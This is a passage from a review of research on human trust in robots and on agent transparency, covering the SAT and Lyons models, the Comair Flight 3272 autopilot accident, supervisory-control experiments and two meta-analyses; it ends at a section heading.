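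They fitted the model to each person's first session, then sorted people into three groups by how much of their trust carried over in good and in bad periods. In the "ambivalent" group (59.2%), roughly as much trust carried over in good periods as in bad ones. The "pessimistic" group (32.6%) lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, and the "optimistic" group (about 8%) did the reverse. These percentages correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, which adds up to 49, not 51. On the second session, the largest errors were smaller with each group's own model than with a single model for everyone. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, they were also smaller than with models fitted to each individual, probably because one session contains too little data about one person.

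The groups show that averages can mislead. The "quick to lose, slow to gain" pattern fit only about a third of these supervisors, though it is often treated as a general law. A mean drop of 1.13 points in a group of 20 could come from everyone losing some trust or from a few people losing nearly all of it, and a designer would need to respond differently in each case.

The model is less convincing as psychology. In the pessimistic group, the fitted value of B is negative in both good and bad periods, so within either kind of period, the model predicts a lower next level of trust when the robots do better. It is hard to believe that people react like this. The choice of three groups was also partly practical, since allowing more produced groups with one member. The model attributes performance to the robots alone, although the supervisor's slider setting partly determined it. A supervisor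 who chose a bad width and then lost trust in the robots would appear as a pessimist.

Williams and colleagues hope that a robot could eventually use such a model to estimate its supervisor's trust and steer that trust towards an appropriate level. The model cannot identify that level, because it predicts how much people will trust the system, not how much they should.

### Aiming for enough trust

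Webb and Hunt propose a different goal, "trust satisficing", named after the economic term for settling for what is good enough. A team would estimate throughout a mission whether trust is sufficient for the next task, instead of waiting for an error and then trying to restore trust. The required amount changes with the task. A slow robot mapping an empty building requires little trust, while an unreliable drone flying close to civilians requires a great deal, even if neither machine has made a mistake that day.

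If trust in the robot no longer matches the level required, the team can try to raise it, for example with an explanation, or lower it if the robot's abilities no longer suit the task. The team can also reduce the trust required by giving a person more control over the robot. The team would agree before the mission on when to transfer control, to avoid negotiating this in an emergency.

Reducing the need for trust is the most interesting of these options because it does not depend on changing the operator's mind. After a wrong forecast, RescueBot could have stopped recommending what to do and passed on its raw rain measurements, leaving the decision to the participant. It would then have mattered less whether trust recovered. This is harder to do when interdependence is required. An operator who cannot lift a beam alone still needs the robot after taking over its controls, but no longer has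 to trust its judgement about when to lift.

The proposal depends on measuring trust without interrupting people to ask about it. Webb and Hunt describe an experiment in which 22 participants each worked with two wheeled robots in an area of about 200 square metres. Sensors tracked everyone's movements, and the experimenters cut communications for a time. Changes in trust over the mission correlated with how closely the participant's movements synchronised with those of the robot they used most. One participant said "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust" after the robot had not come to help them.

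Movement is an appealing measure of trust in joint action because it doesn't depend on people accepting or rejecting advice. But one correlation from 22 people is little evidence on which to base a robot's behaviour during a rescue, and people may also fall out of step because they are tired or looking at something.

"Sufficient" trust also needs a careful definition. If it means enough trust for the operator to cooperate, an unreliable robot could achieve it by apologizing persuasively. Webb and Hunt include dampening for this reason, but deciding when to dampen trust requires an estimate of how reliable the robot is at the current task. A robot that can make this estimate might improve calibration more by reporting it to the operator than by managing the operator's trust.

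## What does an operator need to know about an agent's actions?

Autopilots correct disturbances without telling the pilot, which can hide a worsening problem. On 9 January 1997, Comair Flight 3272, a twin-propeller airliner, was approaching Detroit on autopilot with a thin layer of rough ice on its wings. The FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT* describes how the aircraft began a left turn and kept banking more steeply. The autopilot turned the control wheel right to counter the roll as the bank passed 23 degrees, but the bank still increased. The autopilot disconnected beyond 45 degrees, as the stall warning went off, and the aircraft quickly rolled to 140 degrees. All 29 people on board died.

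The accident investigators blamed the FAA for inadequate icing standards and minimum speeds, and for not making airlines adopt an approved de-icing procedure. They did not name the autopilot as the probable cause, but according to the FAA's *Comair Findings*, they found that the pilots might not have noticed the aircraft's performance gradually deteriorating because the autopilot was flying, and the ice may have been imperceptible.

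Even an autopilot that cannot detect ice could report that it is steering right against a left roll, that this isn't working, and that it will soon reach its limit. On Flight 3272, a good time to report this would have been at about 23 degrees of bank. Instead, the pilots received the stall warning and control of the aircraft at almost the same moment. The FAA later required a device on another aircraft, the Mitsubishi MU-2, that disconnects the autopilot before it can pull the nose up into a stall, according to the trade magazine AIN's *As winter nears, turn off autopilot in icing* (2009). The device gives the pilot more time but doesn't explain what is wrong.

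### Seeing through and seeing into

The autopilot on Flight 3272 was not transparent in either of the field's two senses. The pilots could not "see through" it because it kept them from feeling how the aircraft handled, which might have revealed the ice. They also could not easily "see into" it, because the main sign of its effort was a control wheel movement that was easy to miss during a turn. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that "apparent" is a better word for a machine that people can see into.

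US accident investigators recommended that pilots of such aircraft fly by hand in ice except when they are briefly very busy. Flying by hand lets them feel the aircraft directly. According to AIN's *Icing and autopilot related incidents* (2009), Comair's pilots had learned to rest a leg against the trim wheel, which turns when the autopilot adjusts the nose. They could tell from the wheel's movement that the autopilot was compensating, but not why or how much further it could go. In 2001, the autopilot of another Comair aircraft in ice kept raising the nose as the speed fell, then suddenly disconnected. The aircraft dropped from 17,000 to 10,000 feet before the pilots regained control.

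### The three levels of the SAT model

The best-known answer to what a machine should show comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define transparency as how well an interface helps the operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Their SAT model takes the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating) and asks what the operator needs for each, with the agent itself as the thing to understand:

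- *Level 1* is the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- *Level 2* is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- *Level 3* is what it predicts will happen, how likely success is, and how uncertain these predictions are.

Some later versions treat uncertainty as a separate fourth item.

A hypothetical case shows what each level is useful for. An operator supervises several drones that carry medicine across a flooded district. One drone has 50% of its battery left and is about to fly 18 km along a ridge to a clinic. The flight-planning agent proposes a 24 km route through the valley instead. The drone covers a kilometre per minute on either route and must land with at least 15% of its battery. It normally uses 1.25% per kilometre, but according to the agent's data, a headwind on the ridge doubles that rate.

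| Part of the model | What the agent shows | What the operator might know |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: actions and intent | The drone will go to the clinic through the valley, not along the ridge | A rescue helicopter is working in the valley |
| Level 2: reasoning | Headwind on the ridge doubles battery use, and the drone has to land with 15% | The wind has dropped |
| Level 3: predicted outcomes | Valley: 24 minutes, 20% left. Ridge: 18 minutes, 5% left | The patient needs the medicine within 20 minutes |
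| Uncertainty | The wind reading is 40 minutes old. Similar valley flights landed with 14% to 26% | A newer wind reading is available |

The proposal makes sense given the agent's data, but each row lets the operator notice a different reason why it might be wrong.

The operator does not always need every row. In the theory of situation awareness, each level builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues treat the levels of their own model as separate. They suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome. In the drone example, this display would show that the medicine will arrive too late, but not that the agent is using an old wind reading. Leaving out the reasoning therefore seems safest when the operator is unlikely to know more than the agent about the facts behind it.

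Chen and colleagues also say that they do not expect transparency to increase trust. If the display shows that an agent is unreliable, the operator should trust it less. An operator who learns that the planner uses old wind readings has reason to doubt its routes in changeable weather, but can still trust them on calm days.

A display can show much of this information graphically. Chen and colleagues describe a map on which a proposed route is a dashed line that becomes solid when the operator approves it. In another design, a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner it can arrive, and fainter if it lacks the right equipment. The operator can see at a glance why the agent did not choose the nearest vehicle.

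Uncertainty is harder to show because its format affects how people read it. A rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but the same change as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks very large. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and graphics over single numbers. They also recommend that military displays give the chance of success instead of failure, because people tend to take greater risks when they think in terms of losses. That advice is debatable, since an operator who reads "90% chance of arriving" may give little thought to the other 10%. Showing the chances of both success and failure would avoid favoring either framing.

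### The two-way version

*Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) points out that an agent may understand the situation differently from the operator or misinterpret what the operator wants. The SAT model originally covered only what the agent tells the operator, so *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) extended it to information that flows both ways. This "dynamic" model lets the operator correct the agent at each level, by changing its goal, disputing its reasoning or revising its predictions.

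In the drone case, the operator could tell the agent that the wind has dropped. The agent recalculates the ridge flight at 1.25% per kilometre and finds that the drone would land after 18 minutes with 27.5% of its battery left, so it withdraws its proposal. The new information has changed the agent's reasoning, which changed its prediction and then its plan. In the model, the agent also makes a new plan if events do not match its prediction, for example if the battery drains faster than expected.

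The other addition is that the agent shows its understanding of the operator's task and of the tasks they share. An early example is the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for a group of soldiers. Its display included what the robot had concluded the soldiers were doing, so a soldier could see if it was wrong. The soldiers could not correct it through the display, but the researchers planned to add controls later. The three research programmes that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues review mostly tested what happens when an agent informs a person, so they support the original model better than the extension.

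### Lyons's model

A year before the SAT model, Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, had already included the robot's view of the human. His model has six parts. The first four are "robot-to-human" information, about the robot and its surroundings, and the last two are "robot-of-human" information, which shows what the robot knows about the person. They would apply to the drone planner as follows:

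- *Intentional*: what the agent is for and what principles it follows. The planner puts the safety of the drone ahead of speed.
- *Task*: its current goal, progress, abilities and errors. The drone is 6 km into its flight to the clinic.
- *Analytical*: how it makes decisions. It gets its wind data from a single mast on the ridge.
- *Environment*: what it has registered about terrain, weather, threats and time limits. Rain is moving into the valley.
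- *Teamwork*: who is responsible for what, and how much autonomy the agent currently has. It may propose routes, but the operator has to approve them.
- *Human state*: its estimate of the person's workload, stress or tiredness. It has registered that the operator is handling three alarms.

Lyons illustrates the task part with a search robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. An operator who knows the robot is checking a victim for signs of life will wait, but one who thinks it is returning to base will see the hovering as a fault.

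Lyons also points out that an operator can learn some of this in training. A planner's priorities and its source of wind data rarely change, so the screen doesn't have to show them on every flight. The SAT model is mainly a guide to designing displays, so it is easy to overlook training as an option.

Lyons suggests that a robot could recommend taking on more of the work when it detects that the operator is overloaded, and might even take control if a tired operator becomes a danger. If its estimate of the operator's state is wrong, the operator could lose control of a task for no good reason. The operator therefore needs to see the estimate, and ideally be able to correct it, before the agent acts on it.

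### Disclosing and explaining

Both models treat an agent's reasons as one more kind of information to display. Verhagen separates transparency from explainability. Transparency, or disclosure, covers what the agent is doing, what its goals are and what information it has, while an explanation covers how and why by connecting one piece of information to another.

In Verhagen's example, an agent searching for earthquake victims discloses that its goal is to save all injured children first. A human teammate might conclude that the area contains many children and few adults. The agent is actually following a norm that children are the most vulnerable, but the teammate would know this only if the agent explained it. Verhagen calls a system "interpretable" if people can draw their own conclusions from what it discloses, and "understandable" if they also know how the disclosed information is related.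 Both depend on the person's background knowledge, so a message that is clear to a firefighter may confuse a volunteer.

The distinction between disclosure and explanation roughly matches the first two levels of the SAT model. The agent discloses information at level 1 and explains it at level 2. A level 3 prediction is only disclosure unless the agent also gives the reason for it. Most research on SAT therefore treats better explanation as part of greater transparency, whereas Verhagen would count them as two separate changes.

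Distinguishing what an agent will do from why it will do it helps a designer see what can go wrong. If the planner shows only that a drone will take the valley route instead of the ridge, the operator may wrongly guess that the ridge is blocked and divert the other drones too. An explanation prevents that mistake, but it takes longer to read and may itself be wrong.

### What supervisors and teammates need

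Verhagen argues that what an operator needs to know depends on how autonomous the agent is and how the two rely on each other. An operator supervising drones has to decide whether to accept a proposal, reject it or take over.

To accept or reject a route, the operator needs something to compare it with, such as the predicted outcome of the alternative. Chen and colleagues count it as a separate kind of error when the operator is right to override the agent but makes the wrong adjustment, such as replacing a bad route with an equally bad one. A display that gives good reasons against the valley route but no information about other routes would make this error more likely.

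To take over, the supervisor also has to know what the agent is doing with the controls at that moment, because the agent's corrections stop when it disconnects. On Flight 3272, the autopilot was steering against the roll until it disconnected. If the agent will act unless somebody objects, the supervisor has to know how much time is left to object. Barnes and colleagues describe missile defences that an operator can override until a critical moment, after which they fire automatically.

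Now suppose that the operator is on the flat roof of the clinic instead of in a control room. The drone cannot land there, so it lowers the medicine on a cable and the operator unhooks it. The two now have to act together, and the operator needs several things that a supervisor could mostly do without:

- *Progress*: the drone is four minutes away and coming from the valley side.
- *Need for help*: its camera cannot see the hook, so the operator has to signal when the cable is slack.
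- *Timing of the next action*: it will start lowering the cable in 20 seconds.
- *Its picture of the operator's task*: it has the operator waiting at the north end of the roof.

The last item matters if the operator has moved to the south end to get out of the wind. The drone would lower the package in the wrong place, and the operator couldn't tell from its battery forecast or its reasons for choosing the valley. The list covers much of what Coactive Design calls observability and predictability, but the operator also needs directability, in this case a way to tell the drone to move or wait.

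The reasons for the detour are now less urgent but still relevant. If the drone stops above the roof without lowering anything, the person underneath will want to know why before stepping closer.

The timing of a message also matters. A supervisor can often check a display when they have time, but the person on the roof needs the warning before the cable comes down. In *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency* (2019), Scali and Macredie list the choices an agent has to make about each message: what to communicate, when, by which channel, whether to repeat it, and when to send updates and confirmations. The SAT model covers the first of these choices in detail but offers little guidance on the others. On the roof, a spoken countdown would work better than a map because the operator has to watch the hook.

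### Objections to the models

Designers can interpret the same model differently. Chen and colleagues' original report lists the agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. The Autonomous Squad Member's level 1 display included the strongest current influence on its reasoning, which seems to belong in level 2. Lyons's model has the same problem. He uses "robot-of-human" for the robot's display of the information it has about the person, while van de Merwe and colleagues use it for information that passes from the person to the machine.

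A result about "level 2 transparency" is therefore hard to interpret without a description of what was on the screen. Van de Merwe and colleagues cite an earlier review that found such differences between studies and judged the validation of the transparency models to be incomplete or inconclusive. Of the 17 experiments in their own review, eight used the SAT model, one used Lyons's, and eight did not rely on any single model. All 17 compared less information with more, usually by adding information to the same display. This makes it hard to test whether the levels are separate and whether an operator in a hurry can skip one.

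More information can also overload the operator. Chen and colleagues accept that reading more should increase workload, although most of the reviewed experiments found no increase. Even a small addition can do harm if its meaning is unclear. In one experiment, an agent recommended route changes for a convoy, and a short reason such as "dense fog ahead" made people less likely to accept bad advice. Adding the age of the report ("1 hour") removed most of the benefit. The drone display also gives the age of its wind reading as a number, "40 minutes", and "wind reading may be out of date" would probably be safer.

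Compressing the information is only a partial remedy. Chen and colleagues discuss an icon that used colours and positions to combine five kinds of evidence about how far to trust a system. They note that the icon had too many combinations to remember, and that two versions with different meanings could look almost the same.

Scali and Macredie propose making an agent's messages more abstract when things get busy. In their example, an agent navigates for a human driver with a series of places to visit. When there are only a few places, the agent gives their positions and the order in which to visit them. When new places come in too quickly, it shows only the next one and a map of where the rest are concentrated. The driver would have to practise with both versions beforehand and notice when the agent switches between them. The abstract version would also leave out detail, perhaps including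 the place that the agent should have put first. Scali and Macredie had not yet tested the idea.

A plausible reason can also persuade an operator without being true. "Strong headwind on the ridge" sounds sensible even if the wind has dropped, and an operator who would have questioned a bare instruction may accept it because it comes with a reason. Or the headwind may be real but have nothing to do with how the agent chose the route, as could happen if a separate program writes the explanation afterwards. Checking the wind would not reveal this.

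The evidence on whether an agent's reasons make people more likely to accept bad advice is indirect. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues cite a 1997 study of flight planning in which 36% of the people who saw a system's poor recommendation before exploring the options themselves chose it. This shows that a recommendation can sway people, and a convincing reason might sway them more. But in the convoy experiment, reasons helped people reject bad advice, probably because they could compare "dense fog ahead" with other information about the route.

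This suggests that an agent should give reasons the operator can check, and show the source alongside them. The drone planner could display the live reading from the wind mast next to its claim about the headwind. It could also show both routes before recommending one, so that the operator forms an opinion first, but someone supervising several drones may not have time for that.

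## Does transparency help operators who supervise agents?

In most experiments on transparency, the operator either accepts the agent's proposal or chooses an alternative, like the drone supervisor choosing a route in the flooded district. Operators who see more of the agent's reasoning usually accept more of its good proposals, but results vary on whether they also reject more of its bad ones. There is less evidence about operators who take over from an agent or only watch it.

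### Defending a base with uncrewed vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed uncrewed vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. For each mission, an agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as a second choice. Participants compared the plans on speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities. They also received four intelligence messages, two of which were relevant.

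Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of the eight, outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, made plan A the wrong choice. The basic display showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed. The third also showed uncertainty by fading the affected wedges and vehicle icons and listing doubts such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

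*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, reports the results for the two fuller displays and their improvement over the basic one. The basic display's figures below are calculated from these. The last column combines the other two, weighted for five right plans and three wrong ones in every eight.

| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Correct decisions overall |
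|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| With reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| With reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Participants with the basic display were right only slightly more often than the 63% they would have scored by always accepting plan A. Seeing the agent's reasons helped participants accept right plans and reject wrong ones. Adding information about uncertainty helped them reject wrong plans but made no significant difference to how often they accepted right ones.

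Earlier research had found that such benefits came with a higher workload and slower responses, but Mercado and colleagues found neither. Participants trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the basic one, but their trust in the agent's analysis of information did not change. Mercado and colleagues had expected this, because the information on the display was always accurate even when the recommendation was wrong.

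The experiment's main weakness is that each participant saw only three wrong plans per display, so a person's rejection rate for each display could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Twenty-four missions are also too few to show whether people keep checking an agent's reasons once they are used to the agent.

Of the five studies in Bhaskara's review, this was the only one in which showing operators more than the agent's reasons reliably improved performance. In another, participants planned routes for soldiers accompanied by a robot, and those who also saw the predicted consequences of each route used more fuel than those who saw only the reasons. In a third, participants watched a robot that accompanied soldiers. Predictions improved their situation awareness, but no improvement was detectable when the display also showed uncertainty.

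### Checking the agent's sums

A group at the University of Western Australia has studied a similar choice with many more missions per person. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each completed 200 missions. In each mission, they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles by comparing their scores for travel time, detectability and fuel use. The weights of these three scores varied. Comparing one score was enough when the weights were 80%, 10% and 10%, but students had to compare at least two when the weights were 45%, 45% and 10%. Hazards on the map, such as rain, changed a vehicle's scores if they lay on its path.

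An automated aid called the Recommender proposed one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked a hazard or miscalculated the hazard's effect. After each mission, participants learned whether the Recommender's choice and their own had been right.

Participants used a low-transparency display for 100 missions and a high-transparency display for the other 100, in varying order. The low-transparency display showed only how heavily the Recommender weighted each score. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each score, with bar graphs of the hazards it had counted and the amounts it had added or subtracted. Any hazard it had left out had no symbol on the graph, so participants could find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map. Some correct recommendations also contained errors too small to change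 the choice, so a mistake was not always a reason to reject the advice.

With the high-transparency display, participants accepted about 91% of correct recommendations, compared with 86% with the other display. They rejected 73% of wrong ones, nearly the same as the 72% with the other display. The sensitivity index d′ still rose from 1.8 to 2.2, because accepting more correct recommendations is enough to raise it. Participants also made correct decisions about a second faster, and reported slightly less workload and slightly more trust.

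In 100 missions, these rates give about 82.5 correct decisions with low transparency and 86.5 with high transparency. Nearly all of the four extra correct decisions come from accepting correct advice. With either display, participants accepted about seven wrong recommendations.

The students had first completed 20 practice missions without the Recommender, choosing correctly 83% of the time. With the low-transparency display, the Recommender saved them about two and a half seconds per mission but didn't make their choices better. Practice may explain part of that saving, because the missions without help always came first, but it cannot explain the difference between the two displays, because the experimenters varied their order.

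### Telling operators when to be careful

Operators might catch more errors if something prompted them to check at the right moment. In the same experiment, 67 of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The experimenters explained that these ratings meant 90% and 60%, and the recommendations were right at those rates.

Students used the Recommender's confidence ratings. They rejected 74% of wrong recommendations when the rating was "somewhat confident", but only 64% when it was "highly confident". They also accepted fewer correct recommendations at the lower rating (87% against 91%). Overall, students who saw the ratings did no better than those who didn't, and high transparency did not help them reject wrong recommendations with a high confidence rating.

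*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* contrasts this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on how pilots handle in-flight icing. Pilots who saw an aid's changing confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But low-confidence advice there was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do better by always rejecting it, and some reported doing so. When advice is right 60% of the time, accepting it is usually the better choice. To do better than always accepting it, the operator has to work out which recommendations are wrong.

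*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), from the same group, tested a more direct prompt in another vehicle-management task. Some participants received a message if their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and carefully check the information on display. Others received no feedback about their trust. The experimenters also varied the display's transparency for each person.

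Higher transparency again made decisions more accurate and faster, reduced workload and increased trust. The feedback did not improve accuracy or add to the benefit of transparency. One plausible reason is that the message told people to check without telling them what to look for. A participant who misreads a bar graph gains little by looking at it longer, but might benefit from learning that the Recommender often fails to account for rain.

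### When the agent is usually right

An operator may also stop checking because the agent so rarely makes a mistake. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023). Each of their 193 participants completed 120 missions with a Recommender that was reliable either 65% or 90% of the time. Some saw only its final scores for each vehicle, while others also saw how it had calculated them. Participants had to choose a plan and judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate. An acceptance counted as correct only if they got both right, so these acceptance rates are based on a stricter standard than those in the other experiments.

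People who saw only the final scores made fewer correct acceptances when the Recommender was less reliable. Among those who saw the calculations, its reliability made no significant difference to correct acceptances. This benefits operators with a mediocre agent, whose good advice they might otherwise reject. Those who saw the calculations also took an average of 13.5 seconds to reach a correct decision, compared with 18 seconds for the others, and reported less workload. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that the extra information saved time because it consisted mainly of graphics, while most earlier studies had used text.

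Seeing the calculations did not help participants reject wrong advice more often overall. Participants who saw them rejected 76% of the wrong plans from the less reliable Recommender but only 65% of those from the more reliable one. Participants who saw only the final scores rejected 67% of the wrong plans from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency prevents disuse of an unreliable agent but not misuse of a reliable one, probably because people scrutinise a reliable agent's information less.

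That explanation fits the automation conundrum, but the evidence for it is weak. Gegoff and colleagues did not record where participants looked, and they acknowledge that people may have read the calculations without understanding them. The effect of reliability on rejections did not differ significantly between the two displays (p = 0.12). The more reliable Recommender gave each participant at most 12 wrong plans in 120 missions, so individual rejection rates are imprecise.

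Even if people miss a larger share of a reliable agent's errors, they may make fewer mistakes with it. If an agent gives wrong advice 10 times in 100 and the operator accepts 35% of that wrong advice, the operator makes three or four wrong decisions. If a less reliable agent gives wrong advice 35 times in 100 and the operator accepts 24% of it, the operator makes about eight. The more reliable agent is a poor choice only if its failures are much more serious.

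This experiment also varied the agent's reliability, which makes it possible to check whether people's trust ratings followed it. Average trust was 3.14 out of 5 for the more reliable Recommender and 2.30 for the less reliable one, and the difference was about the same with either display. Transparency therefore did not improve the calibration of reported trust, although it did help people use good advice.

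### Trust built on reliability or on transparency

Hussein and colleagues found a more encouraging result with people who supervised a simulated swarm of drones. As Gegoff and colleagues describe the experiment, the automation was 70% or 90% reliable, and participants worked with or without transparency. When reliability was higher, people accepted more correct recommendations, but they also accepted more wrong ones and more without checking. Transparency increased people's trust in the automation and how accurately they used it at both reliability levels.

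Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022), in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, report that trust built mainly on reliability made people rely more on the swarm and reject fewer of its recommendations overall. They also report that trust built on transparency led people to correctly reject more recommendations, which improved performance.

The distinction makes sense in the drone case. Suppose two operators trust the route planner equally, one because its last 30 routes worked and the other because she has seen how it uses the wind reading. If the wind mast breaks, the second operator has an immediate reason to doubt the next route, but the first probably won't discover the problem until a drone fails to arrive.

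However, experimenters can control how transparent a display is, but not what people base their trust on. If a display exposes an error, people may reject the recommendation no matter how much they trust the agent. The improvement in rejections is therefore evidence that transparency helped, but not that it helped by changing the basis of people's trust.

### Why operators still accept wrong advice

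Transparency helped participants reject wrong advice in the base-defence and swarm experiments but made no clear difference in the two Western Australian experiments with the Recommender. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also cites a 2021 vehicle-management experiment by Bhaskara and others in which participants with more transparency rejected fewer wrong recommendations and were worse at distinguishing correct recommendations from wrong ones.

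The kind of error may explain some of this variation. In the base-defence task, the agent's plans were wrong because of outside information, and participants had their own intelligence messages. A note that the effect of fog is uncertain gives them a good idea of what to look for in those messages. The Recommender's errors were in its own calculations. Its wrong recommendations had the same bars, green outlines and "better" labels as its right ones, so participants had to redo part of the work to tell them apart.

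The agents also differed in how often they were wrong. The base-defence agent was wrong in 38% of missions, the Recommender in the 200-mission experiment in 25%, and the more reliable Recommender in at most 10%. People who see wrong plans more often have more reason to keep checking. No experiment has varied the kind of error and its frequency separately, so it's hard to know which matters more.

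If the kind of error matters, more detail about what the agent considered may not be enough, because an agent cannot warn the operator about a hazard it missed. A separate program could compare the hazards on the map with those in the agent's calculation and highlight any that the calculation left out. The operator would then only have to judge whether the omission mattered.

### Taking over and only watching

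Supervisory control involves more than accepting or rejecting proposals. Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments published between 2000 and the start of 2021 in safety-critical fields, and narrowed 1,575 papers to 17. They sorted these by what the operator had to do.

| Operator's task | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering proposals | 6 | Measured in one study, with mixed results | No change | Mostly better decisions, mixed response times |
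| Supervising and intervening | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower | Mostly better |
| Only monitoring | 6 | Better in one study, otherwise unchanged | Mixed | Hardly measured |

Three of the studies where an agent proposed actions found that transparency helped people both accept right proposals and reject wrong ones. In another, airline pilots assessed an automated planner's suggestions for diverting aircraft to other airports, and checked them less often when the planner was more transparent. The display may have already answered their questions, or it may have been convincing enough to make them complacent, but counting checks can't show which.

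The most useful results for supervision come from tasks in which the operator had to take over. In one, operators supervised drones that displayed their past, present and predicted flight paths and could send messages such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path". Operators with this information had better situation awareness and lower workload, avoided hazards sooner and found more search targets. The message is valuable because the operator learns from it exactly which controls to take over and which to leave to the drone.

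In a study of licensed nuclear operators, the effect of transparency may have depended on where the information appeared. In the first two of three experiments, the displays showed the automation's activity beside the relevant plant component. Operators found the work less complex, responded faster to faults and detected more deviations from normal operation. In the third, an agent performed a cold start-up of the whole plant, and separate displays showed its activities. The benefits disappeared, and operators with the transparent displays detected fewer deviations and verified less information.

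Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that these operators struggled to watch the plant and the agent at once, and that the extra displays drew their attention away from the plant. That seems likely, but the third experiment also changed how much of the work the agent did. Testing the same plant-wide agent with its activities shown on the main displays would reveal whether their placement caused the problem.

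Extra text can also add to operators' workload. In one experiment, people supervised a robot that announced what it detected and how it would turn. When it also announced the purpose of a turn, such as "in order to avoid a collision", they reported more workload, and neither their situation awareness nor their performance improved. Operators who can see both the obstacle and the turn have little need to be told why the robot is turning.

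The studies of monitoring provide less evidence, mainly because participants only watched, for example as passengers in a self-driving car, so their performance was difficult to measure. In one study, when a robot that accompanied soldiers displayed hazards, constraints and uncertainty as well as its actions, observers understood its behaviour better and were better at anticipating what came next. Their eyes also rested longer on the fuller displays, which suggests that they had more to process.

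The review's conclusion is cautiously favourable to transparency, but counting positive and negative findings can be misleading. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and a study of ten people could miss a substantial benefit. Only five of the 17 studies measured situation awareness, workload and performance together. Results also depended on the measure. In an experiment on helicopters working with drones, situation awareness improved on SAGAT, which tests what people know, but not on a questionnaire in which they rated their own awareness.

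### Two meta-analyses

Some of the 17 papers reported too few statistics for van de Merwe and colleagues to combine the results numerically. Two meta-analyses have since tried to combine results from transparency experiments. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, report benefits. The Western Australian group cites their work among the reviews that link transparency with more accurate use of automation, without adding time or workload.

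Rajabiyazdi, who published a doctoral thesis on the subject at the University of Toronto in 2023, is more sceptical in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*. She analysed ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average in comparable studies. She also considers the existing narrative reviews inadequate.

Failing to find an average benefit is different from showing that there is none. If the true effect varies a lot between studies, ten studies give only a rough idea of the average. The standard error of the average effect is about

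√((s² + τ²) ÷ k),

where k is the number of studies, s is the typical standard error of a single study's result, and τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects between studies. In an invented example, ten studies find an average benefit of 0.3 standard deviations, and s is 0.3. If the true effect is the same everywhere, τ is 0 and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.49, which is clearly a benefit. If τ is 0.5, the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.66, which includes no effect at all.

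That much variation would not be surprising, since "transparency" in these experiments can mean a bar graph, a spoken sentence or a second screen. Rajabiyazdi's question is also about comparable studies in general, so the wider interval is the right one to use. A meta-analyst who assumed a single true effect, or included a more uniform set of studies, could reach a more positive conclusion from similar results.

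The choice of outcome could matter even more. In the 200-mission experiment with 131 students, high transparency raised acceptance of correct advice by 0.57 to 0.70 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but had no detectable effect on rejection of wrong advice. A meta-analyst would therefore find good evidence for transparency if they measured performance by the first outcome, but none if they used the second. Sensitivity, which combines both, improved by 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations.

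Tasks and comparisons also differ. An analysis would probably find a larger benefit from transparency if most of its studies asked operators to accept or reject proposals than if it also included plant-wide automation or robots that people only watched. The benefit is also larger when the plainer display shows less. In the base-defence experiment, operators accepted correct plans 11 percentage points more often when they saw reasons with the plan than when they saw the plan alone, and adding uncertainty raised acceptance by only two more points.

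The two meta-analyses may therefore both be right. Transparency could help people judge an agent's proposals but have no dependable effect on performance across every kind of supervision. This is the more plausible reading of the individual experiments, but confirming it would require comparing the studies and outcomes in each analysis. More experiments with the Recommender would measure its benefits more precisely, but they share a laboratory and a task, so they cannot show how much the effect of transparency varies in other settings.

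## Does transparency work differently when human and agent depend on each other?

Results from supervisory control may not apply when a person has to act together with an agent. Testing this requires varying both how much the agent communicates and how much the person depends on it, and very few experiments have done so.

### A rescue with a silent or a talkative robot

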